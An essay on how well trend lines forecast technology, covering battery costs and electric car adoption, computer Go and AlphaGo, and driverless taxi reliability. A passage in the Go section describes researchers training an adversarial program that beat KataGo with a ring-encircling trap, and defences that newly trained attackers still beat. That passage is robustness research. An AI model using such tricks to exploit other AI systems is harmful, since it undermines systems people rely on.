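An observer in 1999 could have seen that the EV1 met two of the signposts, since it was a full-size working car and people outside GM were paying to drive it. GM's funding was a warning sign, because a rule forced the company to spend the money and it would be better off if the rule ended.

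### A battery for camcorders

The missing component was the lithium-ion battery, which Sony had introduced in 1991 for its camcorders. Lithium ions move from one electrode to the other during charging and back when the battery supplies power. The battery stores a lot of energy for its weight because lithium is the lightest metal and each cell gives about 3.7 volts, compared with 2 for lead–acid and 1.2 for nickel–metal hydride.

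Early lithium-ion batteries were far too expensive for cars, but their price mattered little to camcorder buyers. At $3,000 per kWh, a 10-watt-hour camcorder battery costs $30, while a 60 kWh car battery costs $180,000. Since batteries were practical in electronics at a much higher price per kWh than in cars, electronics companies could pay for improvements for more than a decade before a carmaker could afford the result. Nissan tried lithium-ion cells in a car, the Altra, as early as 1998, but built only about 200.

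Phone and laptop makers wanted smaller and lighter batteries, so battery manufacturers packed more energy into cells of the same size while the price fell. In 2003 AC Propulsion, a small Californian company, replaced the lead–acid batteries in its prototype sports car with thousands of laptop cells. Its co-founder Alan Cocconi had gained useful experience from GM's failed attempt, having designed electronics for the Impact.

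### Who paid next

Tesla licensed AC Propulsion's technology and began delivering its first car, the Roadster, in 2008. The battery contained 6,831 cells of the type used in laptops, stored 53 kWh and weighed about 450 kilograms, so it held almost four times as much energy per kilogram as the EV1's first pack. The official range was 393 kilometres. Tesla sold about 2,450 Roadsters at $100,000 or more, to people who could afford an expensive battery and wanted a fast car.

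Nissan aimed at ordinary families with the Leaf, which went on sale in December 2010 with a 24 kWh battery. At that year's average pack price, about $1,000 per kWh in 2010 dollars, the battery would have cost $24,000, almost three-quarters of the car's $32,780 list price. Nissan probably paid less than the average, but the battery still made a modest car expensive. American buyers could get a federal tax credit of up to $7,500.

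These years looked bad at the time, and might have seemed like a repeat of the 1990s. The battery maker A123 went bankrupt in 2012, and Better Place, which had raised about $850 million to build battery-swapping stations, went bankrupt in 2013.

Tesla survived partly because of the California rule that had failed to save the EV1. The state still gave carmakers credits for zero-emission cars, and companies that made too few of these cars could buy credits from others. Tesla's first quarterly profit, $11 million in early 2013, depended on $68 million from selling credits. In 2016, about 325,000 people paid $1,000 each within a week to reserve a Model 3, which Tesla promised to sell for $35,000. Deliveries began in 2017, and the company came close to bankruptcy while it struggled to speed up production.

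China's government provided the largest and most persistent funding. It began subsidising electric vehicles in selected cities in 2009, extended the subsidies to private buyers, and kept a national purchase subsidy until the end of 2022. Large cities made number plates scarce or expensive for petrol cars and easier to get for electric ones. From 2015 to 2019 an official list of approved battery makers steered the subsidies towards Chinese suppliers. Among the suppliers that benefited were BYD, which started out making phone batteries, and CATL, whose founders had previously run a company that made batteries for phones and music players.

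The Space Shuttle also had government money for thirty years, and launches stayed expensive. In China, the state reduced its subsidy per electric car as sales grew, a trend an observer could have checked each year.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula:

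C(x) = C0 × (x/x0)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, and C0 is the cost when cumulative production was x0. The larger b is, the faster the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which the cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling leaves 80% of the cost. A tenfold fall takes ln(0.1)/ln(0.8), or about 10.3 doublings, by which time cumulative production has grown about 1,280 times. Small differences in the learning rate matter a great deal:

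| Learning rate | Doublings for a tenfold price fall | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 15.3 | about 39,000 times |
| 20% | 10.3 | about 1,280 times |
| 24% | 8.4 | about 335 times |
| 30% | 6.5 | about 88 times |

Early doublings of cumulative production come quickly because so little has been made. Petrol cars benefited from this when they were new. Model T costs followed Wright's law well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). Part of the electric car's problem in the 1910s was that the cost of petrol cars was falling faster.

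The rates of 14% and 30% in the table are the lowest and highest that earlier studies found for lithium-ion cells. To resolve the disagreement, Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, traced 25 price series to their original sources. They found that cell prices, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by about 97% since 1991. Between 1992 and 2016, prices fell by an average of 13% a year, and the learning rate was 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones, the type Tesla took from laptops. Including gains in the energy stored per unit of volume raises the rate for all cells to 27%.

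Even with one agreed set of prices, the measured learning rate depends on which years are included. The fit also can't show that making more batteries made them cheaper. Prices correlated with time and the number of patents about as well as with production, because all three rose together. Ziegler and Trancik show that, depending on which earlier study's prices are used, simple projections put the year when cells would reach $75 per kWh anywhere from 2009 to 2027.

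### How well such curves predict

Nagy and colleagues tested several such laws in 2013 on dozens of technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but a simpler rule, that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was nearly as accurate. This rule is a version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If production grows by a steady percentage, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, so the two laws predict almost the same thing. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

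Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the forecast error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5% for each extra year ahead, in a passage that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a model that is easier to use. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + μ + noise

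The trend μ is negative for an improving technology. Because each year starts from wherever the last one ended, bad luck isn't automatically undone, and errors accumulate. There is a second source of error, since the forecaster has to estimate μ from a limited past. If K is the typical size of the yearly noise and the forecaster has m past yearly changes, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

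K × √(τ + τ²/m)

If a cost falls by 13% a year on average, with yearly noise of 0.1 (about 10%) and 15 past changes to learn from, the forecast for ten years ahead is a fall of 75%. The typical error is 0.1 × √(10 + 100/15), or 0.41 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. About two times in three, the cost should therefore end up between 17% and 37% of where it started. It is fairly safe to predict that the cost will fall, but a typical error would mean reaching a given price about three years early or late.

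Farmer and Lafond tested this approach by using only earlier data to forecast the later costs of 53 technologies. Trends sometimes changed suddenly, but not often enough to ruin the forecasts. Costs don't always fall, however. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive over the decades in which the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000. Forecasters need a measured trend for the particular technology, because a new or promising technology won't necessarily get cheaper. Such tests may also leave out technologies that failed early, because testing a forecast requires many years of recorded prices.

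Forecasters have also tended to be too cautious. A 2021 study compared expert forecasts with models of this kind for six energy technologies. Every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024).

### Battery forecasts and what happened

The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed battery prices since 2010. Colin McKerracher, who heads its transport work, gives an average inflation-adjusted pack price of $1,474 per kWh for 2010 and $108 for 2025. Applying the long-run decline of 13% a year to the 2010 price gives a forecast of about $182 for 2025. That is 1.7 times the actual price, and the forecast would have reached $108 about four years late. The comparison is rough because the 13% rate describes cells rather than complete packs and includes data from after 2010.

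Experts at the time were too pessimistic about battery costs. In late 2009 a National Research Council committee saw limited scope for dramatic reductions, and the Boston Consulting Group's 2010 cost forecast also proved much too high. Sales forecasts were often too optimistic, especially those from people selling or promoting the cars, such as Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, and the Obama administration. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, instead expected very slow growth.

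| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | National Research Council: pack costs fall about 35% by 2020 | They fell almost 90% |
| 2009 | Ghosn: 10% of the world's new cars are electric in 2020 | About 4%, including plug-in hybrids |
| 2010 | Boston Consulting Group: $360–440 per kWh in 2020 | $137 |
| 2011 | Obama: 1 million plug-in cars on US roads by 2015 | About 400,000; the total reached 1 million in 2018 |
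| 2012 | China's government: 5 million plug-in vehicles by 2020 | Roughly met |
| 2015 | OPEC: 46 million electric cars in the world in 2040 | China alone had 44 million by the end of 2025 |
| 2020 | China's government: 20% of new vehicles in 2025 | Almost 55% of new cars |
| 2020 | BloombergNEF: $101 per kWh in 2023 | $139 |
| 2021 | BloombergNEF: under $100 per kWh in 2024 | $115 |

The last two rows show that the bias towards caution ended. After a decade of steep price falls, analysts expected the trend to continue, but raw materials became expensive and the average pack price rose 7% to $151 in 2022 (Energy-Storage.news, *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*). The forecast for 2024 had included a temporary rise, but only to $135, according to Energy-Storage.news. The later prices come from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

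Analysts often treated a battery pack price of $100 per kWh as the usability threshold, at which an electric car could match a petrol car's price without subsidy. In 2021 they expected the average pack to reach it in 2024. At the end of 2026 it still hasn't, so the date has slipped by at least three years in five, a slope of at least 0.6. Yet the electric share of world car sales rose from about 4% in 2020 to 25% in 2025. The world average obscured the mass market developing in China, where batteries had already passed the threshold, at $84 per kWh in 2025. According to McKerracher, electric cars there had by then reached price parity in almost all segments.

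### Battery prices in 2026

The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose 5% in 2026 to $117 per kWh, according to BloombergNEF's December survey. It was the second rise since the series began, and a year earlier the firm had expected a 3% fall. BloombergNEF has restated its 2025 figure from $108 to $111, presumably for inflation, and the 5% is measured from the restated figure. The average is still 92% below its 2010 level, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

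Electric cars contributed little to the 2026 rise in battery pack prices. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that prices rose 23% for batteries that store electricity for power grids and data centres, but only 2%, to $104 per kWh, for electric car packs. At that price, a 60 kWh car battery costs about $6,200. Average prices across all types of pack were $88 per kWh in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, where tariffs and local production raised prices by 16%.

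In Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, Evelina Stoikou of BloombergNEF sees the rise in battery prices as a sign of a maturing industry. She still expects batteries to get cheaper, but more gradually. Wright's law also predicts a slower decline, because each doubling of cumulative production now requires making an enormous number of batteries.

### Where the mass market has arrived

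Buyers bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars sold, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Global EV Outlook 2026*. That total includes plug-in hybrids, which also have an engine and made up about 35% of it. The newest European and American figures count only cars that run on batteries alone, so the columns below are not directly comparable.

| Market | Electric share of new cars, 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
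|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | 24% in the first half; 29% expected for the year |
| China | almost 55% | more than 60% expected for the year |
| Europe | 28% | EU, January–October: 23.4%, battery only |
| United States | about 10% | July–September: 6.4%, battery only |

Electric cars are in ordinary use in China. The state still supports them, but its 2025 trade-in scheme paid 20,000 yuan towards an electric car and 15,000 towards a conventional one, so the extra incentive was only 5,000 yuan, or about $700. Chinese manufacturers have production costs about 35% below those in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026).

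China's rising electric share partly reflects a shrinking car market. Total car sales fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, and the IEA expects electric sales for the year to stay near their 2025 level. Manufacturers have turned to exports. Over 18 months they shipped more than a million electric cars that buyers abroad had not yet registered. Some of these are in transit, but others are probably piling up unsold.

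Europe is catching up quickly. *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the battery-only share of new cars in the EU rose from 16.4% in the first ten months of 2025 to 23.4% in the same period of 2026. In October 2026 it reached 29.8%, and plug-in hybrids added 10.9% (GeekRadar, *Three in four new EU cars were electrified in October*, 2026). Battery cars outsold petrol and diesel cars combined that month, by 279,799 to 210,147, though hybrids without a plug outsold either group (Nedelea, *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October*, 2026). Stricter EU emission limits and cheaper models had already raised sales in 2025, and an energy crisis caused by war in the Middle East has since made petrol less attractive. In Norway, electric cars already made up about 97% of sales in 2025.

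Growth has also spread to poorer countries that buy cheap Chinese cars or make their own. Electric cars were nearly 40% of new car sales in Vietnam in 2025 and nearly 30% in Uruguay. Their share was at least 10% in about 40 countries, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026).

The market has stalled in several rich countries. In Japan, where carmakers have concentrated on hybrids and many people cannot charge at home, the electric share was below 3%. Canada's share fell from nearly 17% to 11% in 2025, partly because a federal rebate ended. The US Congress ended federal tax credits after September 2025 and removed the penalties for missing fuel-economy standards. Buyers rushed to beat the deadline, and a year later quarterly sales were 39.5% lower, according to Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026).

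The American slump shows how much of the demand depended on policy, but the market has held up far better than it did at the end of the EV1, when California weakened its rule and electric cars almost disappeared from American showrooms. In the third quarter of 2026, with the federal credit gone, Americans still bought 262,649 electric cars, about 235 times the number of EV1s GM ever built.

Even where sales of electric cars have risen sharply, most cars on the road still burn petrol or diesel, because people keep their cars for many years. Electric cars make up about 13% of cars in China and about 5% worldwide.

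## Machines that beat the best Go players

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. At the time, the best programs for Go, a board game invented in China more than 2,500 years ago, could not challenge a decent amateur. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Unlike the other goals here, the goal in Go was to win rather than to make a product, so the stage that matters most is demonstration.

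### Why the methods that won at chess failed

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those and so on. If a player has b choices per turn and a game lasts d turns, there are about b^d possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at 35 and d at 80 for chess, which makes about 10^124 games. Go has 250 choices and 150 turns, which makes about 10^360.

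No computer can search chess or Go to the end, so a chess program stops after a certain number of moves and scores the positions it has reached. A simple rule does this fairly well: a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with adjustments for where the pieces stand. Go has no such rule, which Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto call the bigger problem in *Go-bot, go* (2014). All stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which a single stone may decide.

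The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) estimated that a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to look 14 moves ahead, and would still have no good way to tell which resulting position was best. Programmers therefore tried to write down what good players know. The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the time, contained about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. But expert players often recognise a good move without being able to explain it.

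Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a newspaper reporter, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. In 2016 the same reporter asked him about the prediction, and he replied, "I was way off", according to an article that Deccan Herald reprinted.

### Monte Carlo tree search

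In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom published a method that needed no scoring rule. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* estimates how good a position is by playing the rest of the game at random many times and averaging the results. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already tried, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tested.

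2. Expand. When it reaches the end of the explored part, it adds one new position.

3. Simulate. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until someone wins.

4. Update. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position along the path it selected, and discards the random moves.

A common rule for the first step picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here w is the number of wins in n tries of that move, N is the number of tries of all moves from the position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 tries and another 4 of 10. With c = 1, the first scores 0.82 and the second 1.09, so the program tries the second again. Ten tries are too few to dismiss it. As the program runs more simulations, it spends most of them on each side's best replies. The average result then approaches that of good play, even though every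 simulation ends in random moves.

When the time is up, the program usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest winning rate. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a move that has won 7 of 10 tries with one that has won 65,000 of 100,000. The 70% could easily be off by 15 percentage points, while the 65% is accurate to a fraction of a point.

Go programs could now use more processors to play more simulated games. From about 2000 to 2006, faster computers had barely helped them, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

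### What a trend line would have predicted in 2014

A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones a program needs to beat a professional is a convenient measure of progress. The table lists some of the best wins against professionals, mostly from the match records at computer-go.info. The 2008 game comes from the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. The last column uses computer-go.info's conversion, in which each stone is worth one amateur grade (a "dan"), each professional grade is worth a third of a stone, and a top-grade professional counts as 9.

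| Year | Program | Opponent's professional grade | Handicap stones | Implied strength of program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | 8 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 2010 | Zen | 4 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 2011 | Zen | 6 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2012 | Zen | 9 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | 9 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | 9 | 4 | 5.5 |

A straight line fitted to all six rows rises by one grade a year and reaches 9 in 2016 or 2017. A line fitted to the first four rows reaches 9 in 2015, and one fitted to the last three never does. The date also depends heavily on the first row. The professional who lost to MoGo thought it played at 2 to 3 dan, and using 2.5 for that row moves the date to about 2019.

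These are also selected victories, mostly in single games, and the programs lost other games at the same handicaps. MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer, while some later programs used ordinary machines. Every top-grade professional is a 9 on the scale, although the best are much stronger than the rest.

Experts gave more weight to the recent slowdown. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that progress had been slower over the past few years, though they still expected programs to match the best players eventually. That March, after Crazy Stone won with a four-stone handicap, Coulom guessed that a program might win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like making predictions. In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had also estimated about ten years. The expected date had therefore moved back one year for each year that passed, from 2017 to 2024,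 though the two forecasts came from different people. Forecasts for rockets and speech recognition were also moving later shortly before those goals were met.

Hsu's date was almost exactly right, but he wrongly doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part. The trend line was also right partly by luck, because the established programs had fallen behind it and a new one had jumped far above it. In March 2016, a week after the new program had beaten one of the world's best players, Zen still took a three-stone handicap to beat a top-grade professional. That implies a strength of 6.5, while the line through all six rows had reached about 8.5.

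### How AlphaGo chose its moves

The new program, AlphaGo, came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Its main additions were deep neural networks, the kind of program that had revived speech recognition. In December 2014 and February 2015, two groups, one of which included DeepMind researchers, published networks that predicted experts' moves, according to a University of Alberta timeline. They processed the board as an image, much as other networks processed photographs. Without looking ahead, such a network won about one game in nine against established programs.

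One of AlphaGo's two main networks, the policy network, proposed moves. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and it correctly predicted the player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy then played against past versions of itself, adjusting its connections to win more often, and went on to beat the original in more than 80% of games.

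The value network estimated who would win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. This brought its error to 0.226 on positions it had seen and 0.234 on new ones.

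AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search, but the networks changed two of the steps. In selection, it picked the move with the highest average result plus a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + n)

where P is the probability that the policy network gave the move and n is how often the search had tried it. Moves that an expert would hardly consider therefore got little attention. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

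The copy that had learned from self-play was the stronger player but was worse at proposing moves for the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the self-play copy concentrated on one.

### Results, and how much came from hardware

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on one machine. In October 2015, a version running on many machines played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, and won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five faster, informal games they also played.

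DeepMind rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning. It also tested AlphaGo with parts removed:

| Player | Processors | Graphics chips | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo without either network | 48 | 0 | 1,457 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 48 | 8 | 2,077 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 48 | 8 | 2,416 |
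| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | n/a | n/a | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

Most of the jump came from the method, since the two networks together added 1,433 points, while moving from one machine to more than a thousand processors added only 250. Even the one-machine version was 961 points above Crazy Stone, which used two-thirds as many processors but no graphics chips.

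However, the method depended on modern hardware. The policy network took about 3 milliseconds to propose a move, 1,500 times as long as the simple rule AlphaGo used in its quick simulated games. With one graphics chip instead of eight, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2,181. Training the networks took 50 graphics chips about 29 days in total, or about four years for a single chip. As in speech recognition, another industry had paid to develop those chips.

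Nobody can measure how much DeepMind's staff added to AlphaGo's rating. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, while Crazy Stone was largely Coulom's own work and sold in a worldwide market of about a million dollars. But other teams caught up quickly after DeepMind published its method. By July 2017, Zen and a Taiwanese program, CGI, had each beaten Chou Chun-hsun, a top-grade professional, twice without a handicap. Zen had a corporate sponsor by then, so its wins don't show what one enthusiast could do. Still, DeepMind's money and staff probably brought the result forward by a few years at most.

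### Six weeks of notice

DeepMind kept the Fan Hui match secret until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo*, along with a match that March against Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. The public had six weeks' notice before the first game on 9 March. By then, DeepMind's staff had known for five months that their program could beat a professional.

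The announcement of AlphaGo mentioned expert predictions that a win over a top professional was at least ten years away. The AlphaGo paper makes a similar claim, citing two surveys from 2000 and 2002 and one magazine article from 2014, so the forecasts were mostly old. An outsider who followed the papers on move-predicting networks had more than a year's warning that something had changed, though none of those papers predicted when a program would beat a top professional.

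In January 2016 it was still reasonable to expect Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten in October, was more than two stones weaker than a top-grade professional by computer-go.info's conversion, and Lee said he was confident. But AlphaGo had improved since October, and it won four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move that AlphaGo answered badly. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Its successor learned the game without any human examples, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

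### Losing to people again

People have long been able to exploit a particular program's faults. In 1995 two of three trainee professionals lost to HandTalk, then a leading program, after giving it 13 stones. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur, gave a commercial version 20 stones and won after studying its weaknesses over many games. According to Computer-go.info, which records both results, this would be harder with Monte Carlo programs because their random element makes it difficult to set up a blunder in advance.

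Go programs far above human level could still be beaten. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a free program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo's. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, although it did not play Go well in general. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to respond until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

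In 2024 a team that included some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. A network can therefore learn to avoid many examples of a mistake without learning the general rule behind them.

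Computers have beaten the best Go players in normal matches since March 2016, but if the goal was a program that no person could beat, they had not met it by 2024. A rating would not have revealed this gap, because ratings average results against opponents who are trying to play well, and Pelrine was looking for one specific flaw.

People had also expected a win at Go to show more about AI than it did. The 1997 article said that if a computer beat a Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". In 2016 its author no longer thought so, and quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that AlphaGo could not even transfer its skill to a similar game with different rules.

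## Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has to cope with roadworks, power cuts and police officers directing traffic by hand, and its mistakes can kill people, whereas the rules of Go never change and a program can lose a million practice games without hurting anyone. Research vehicles drove themselves on motorways in the 1980s, but the public could not buy a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until October 2020.

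### From Munich to the DARPA challenges

After the motorway run of 1987, Ernst Dickmanns's team fitted smaller cameras and computers into a Mercedes saloon. In 1995 the car drove itself for about 95% of a trip from Munich to Denmark and back. Its longest stretch without human help was 158 kilometres, but the average was about 9.

The Pentagon's DARPA organised three races for vehicles with nobody aboard. In 2004 it offered $1 million for completing a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert, but the best entry got stuck after 7.4 miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won. The 2007 race covered about 60 miles in a mock town on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Six teams finished, and Carnegie Mellon's won.

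Google hired several leaders of these teams and started its own project in 2009. Google's founders chose ten 100-mile routes on California roads, and by late 2010 the cars had completed all ten without a person touching the controls. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

### The promises of 2015 to 2018

In three years, driverless cars went from covering 7 miles to driving on city streets, which persuaded many people that the rest would be quick. Carmakers and technology companies began to announce dates by which they expected to have driverless cars ready.

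| Date | Company | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Its cars still needed a supervising driver in 2025 |
| August 2016 | Ford | Taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | It closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft | Most of its rides in driverless cars by 2021 | It sold its driverless unit in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
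| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | It had about 4,500 vehicles in November 2026 |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of them had come true, even late.

The retreat from driverless cars began in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Uber gave up its driverless unit in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Apple abandoned its car project in 2024.

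Cruise got much further, becoming the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the company had not been open about what happened, and Cruise stopped operating nationwide. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, ended the project in December 2024.

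Waymo gave about six times as many robotaxi rides in 2024 as in 2023. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that sceptics must have felt vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, but the order applied only to Cruise.

### What a demonstration can prove

Most driving is easy, so a driverless car can impress its passengers for hours without meeting a situation it can't handle. Its safety depends on how rare those situations are, and finding that out takes a lot of driving.

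Suppose a car has one serious failure per N miles on average. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − 1/N)^n ≈ e^(−n/N)

This falls to 5% when n = N × ln 20, or about 3N. If a car has driven 3N miles without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails no more often than once per N miles. The same rule gives the most that earlier demonstrations could have shown, if we count each as flawless:

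| Demonstration | Distance | Failure rate it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's van, 1987 | 12 miles | More than one per 4 miles |
| DARPA's mock town, 2007 | 60 miles | More than one per 20 miles |
| Google's ten routes, 2010 | 1,000 miles | More than one per 330 miles |

Even the last row overstates the cars' reliability, because Google's team could repeat a route until the car completed it. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. The cars of 2010 could have crashed a thousand times as often, or about once every 530 miles, and still have produced the same demonstration.

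Fatal crashes are far rarer. The United States had 37,654 in 2023 over about 3.25 trillion miles, or one per 86 million miles, so 3N is about 260 million miles. The rate has fallen since, so the required distance is now longer. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, used a similar calculation to show that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive far enough.

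Waymo passed 300 million autonomous miles in October 2026, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). That would be enough if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash, but at least two had been by late 2025. In both cases another driver ran into the Waymo, but the crashes still count because the national figure includes crashes regardless of fault. Two fatal crashes raise the requirement from 3N to about 6.3N. However, the national total counts a two-vehicle crash once, while the crash would appear in the records of both vehicles' owners. Adjusting for that brings N closer to 55 million miles and the requirement to about 350 million. Waymo was close to that distance, but further fatal crashes would raise the requirement.

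The formula also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same and that failures are independent of each other. None of this is true of a company that updates its software and keeps moving into new cities. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that replies were late and stopped cars blocked intersections. Millions of miles of ordinary driving would not have exposed this problem, because it appeared only when many cars needed help at the same time.

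### How Waymo grew

Waymo made the problem easier by limiting where its cars drive. Its staff first drive a city's streets to build a detailed three-dimensional map, which the cars compare with their laser, radar and camera readings to locate themselves. Specialists then test the cars from behind the wheel. When Waymo judges the system ready, it removes the specialists, usually carries its own employees first, and then opens the service to the public and expands the area. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the same sequence of mapping and then testing with specialist drivers.

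Better and cheaper components helped make driverless taxis possible. Neural networks trained on graphics chips had already transformed speech recognition and Go, and they made it much easier to identify pedestrians and predict their behavior. The spinning laser sensor on Google's first cars cost about $75,000, and in 2017 Waymo said that designing its own had cut the price by 90%.

When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote worker, who can answer a question or suggest a path. The car still steers and brakes itself. In early 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

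Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and took almost three more years to start charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. After that it grew quickly:

| Year | Rides | US cities | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 700,000 | 2 | a few hundred |
| 2024 | more than 4 million | 3 | about 700 |
| 2025 | 15 million | 5 | about 2,500 in November |
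| 2026 | more than 400,000 a week in February | 15 in October | 4,488 in November |

The ride figures for 2025 and 2026 and the latest count of cities come from *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Counts of cities vary by one or two, depending on whether neighbouring cities are counted separately. After the September launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for example, the count was 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) and 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

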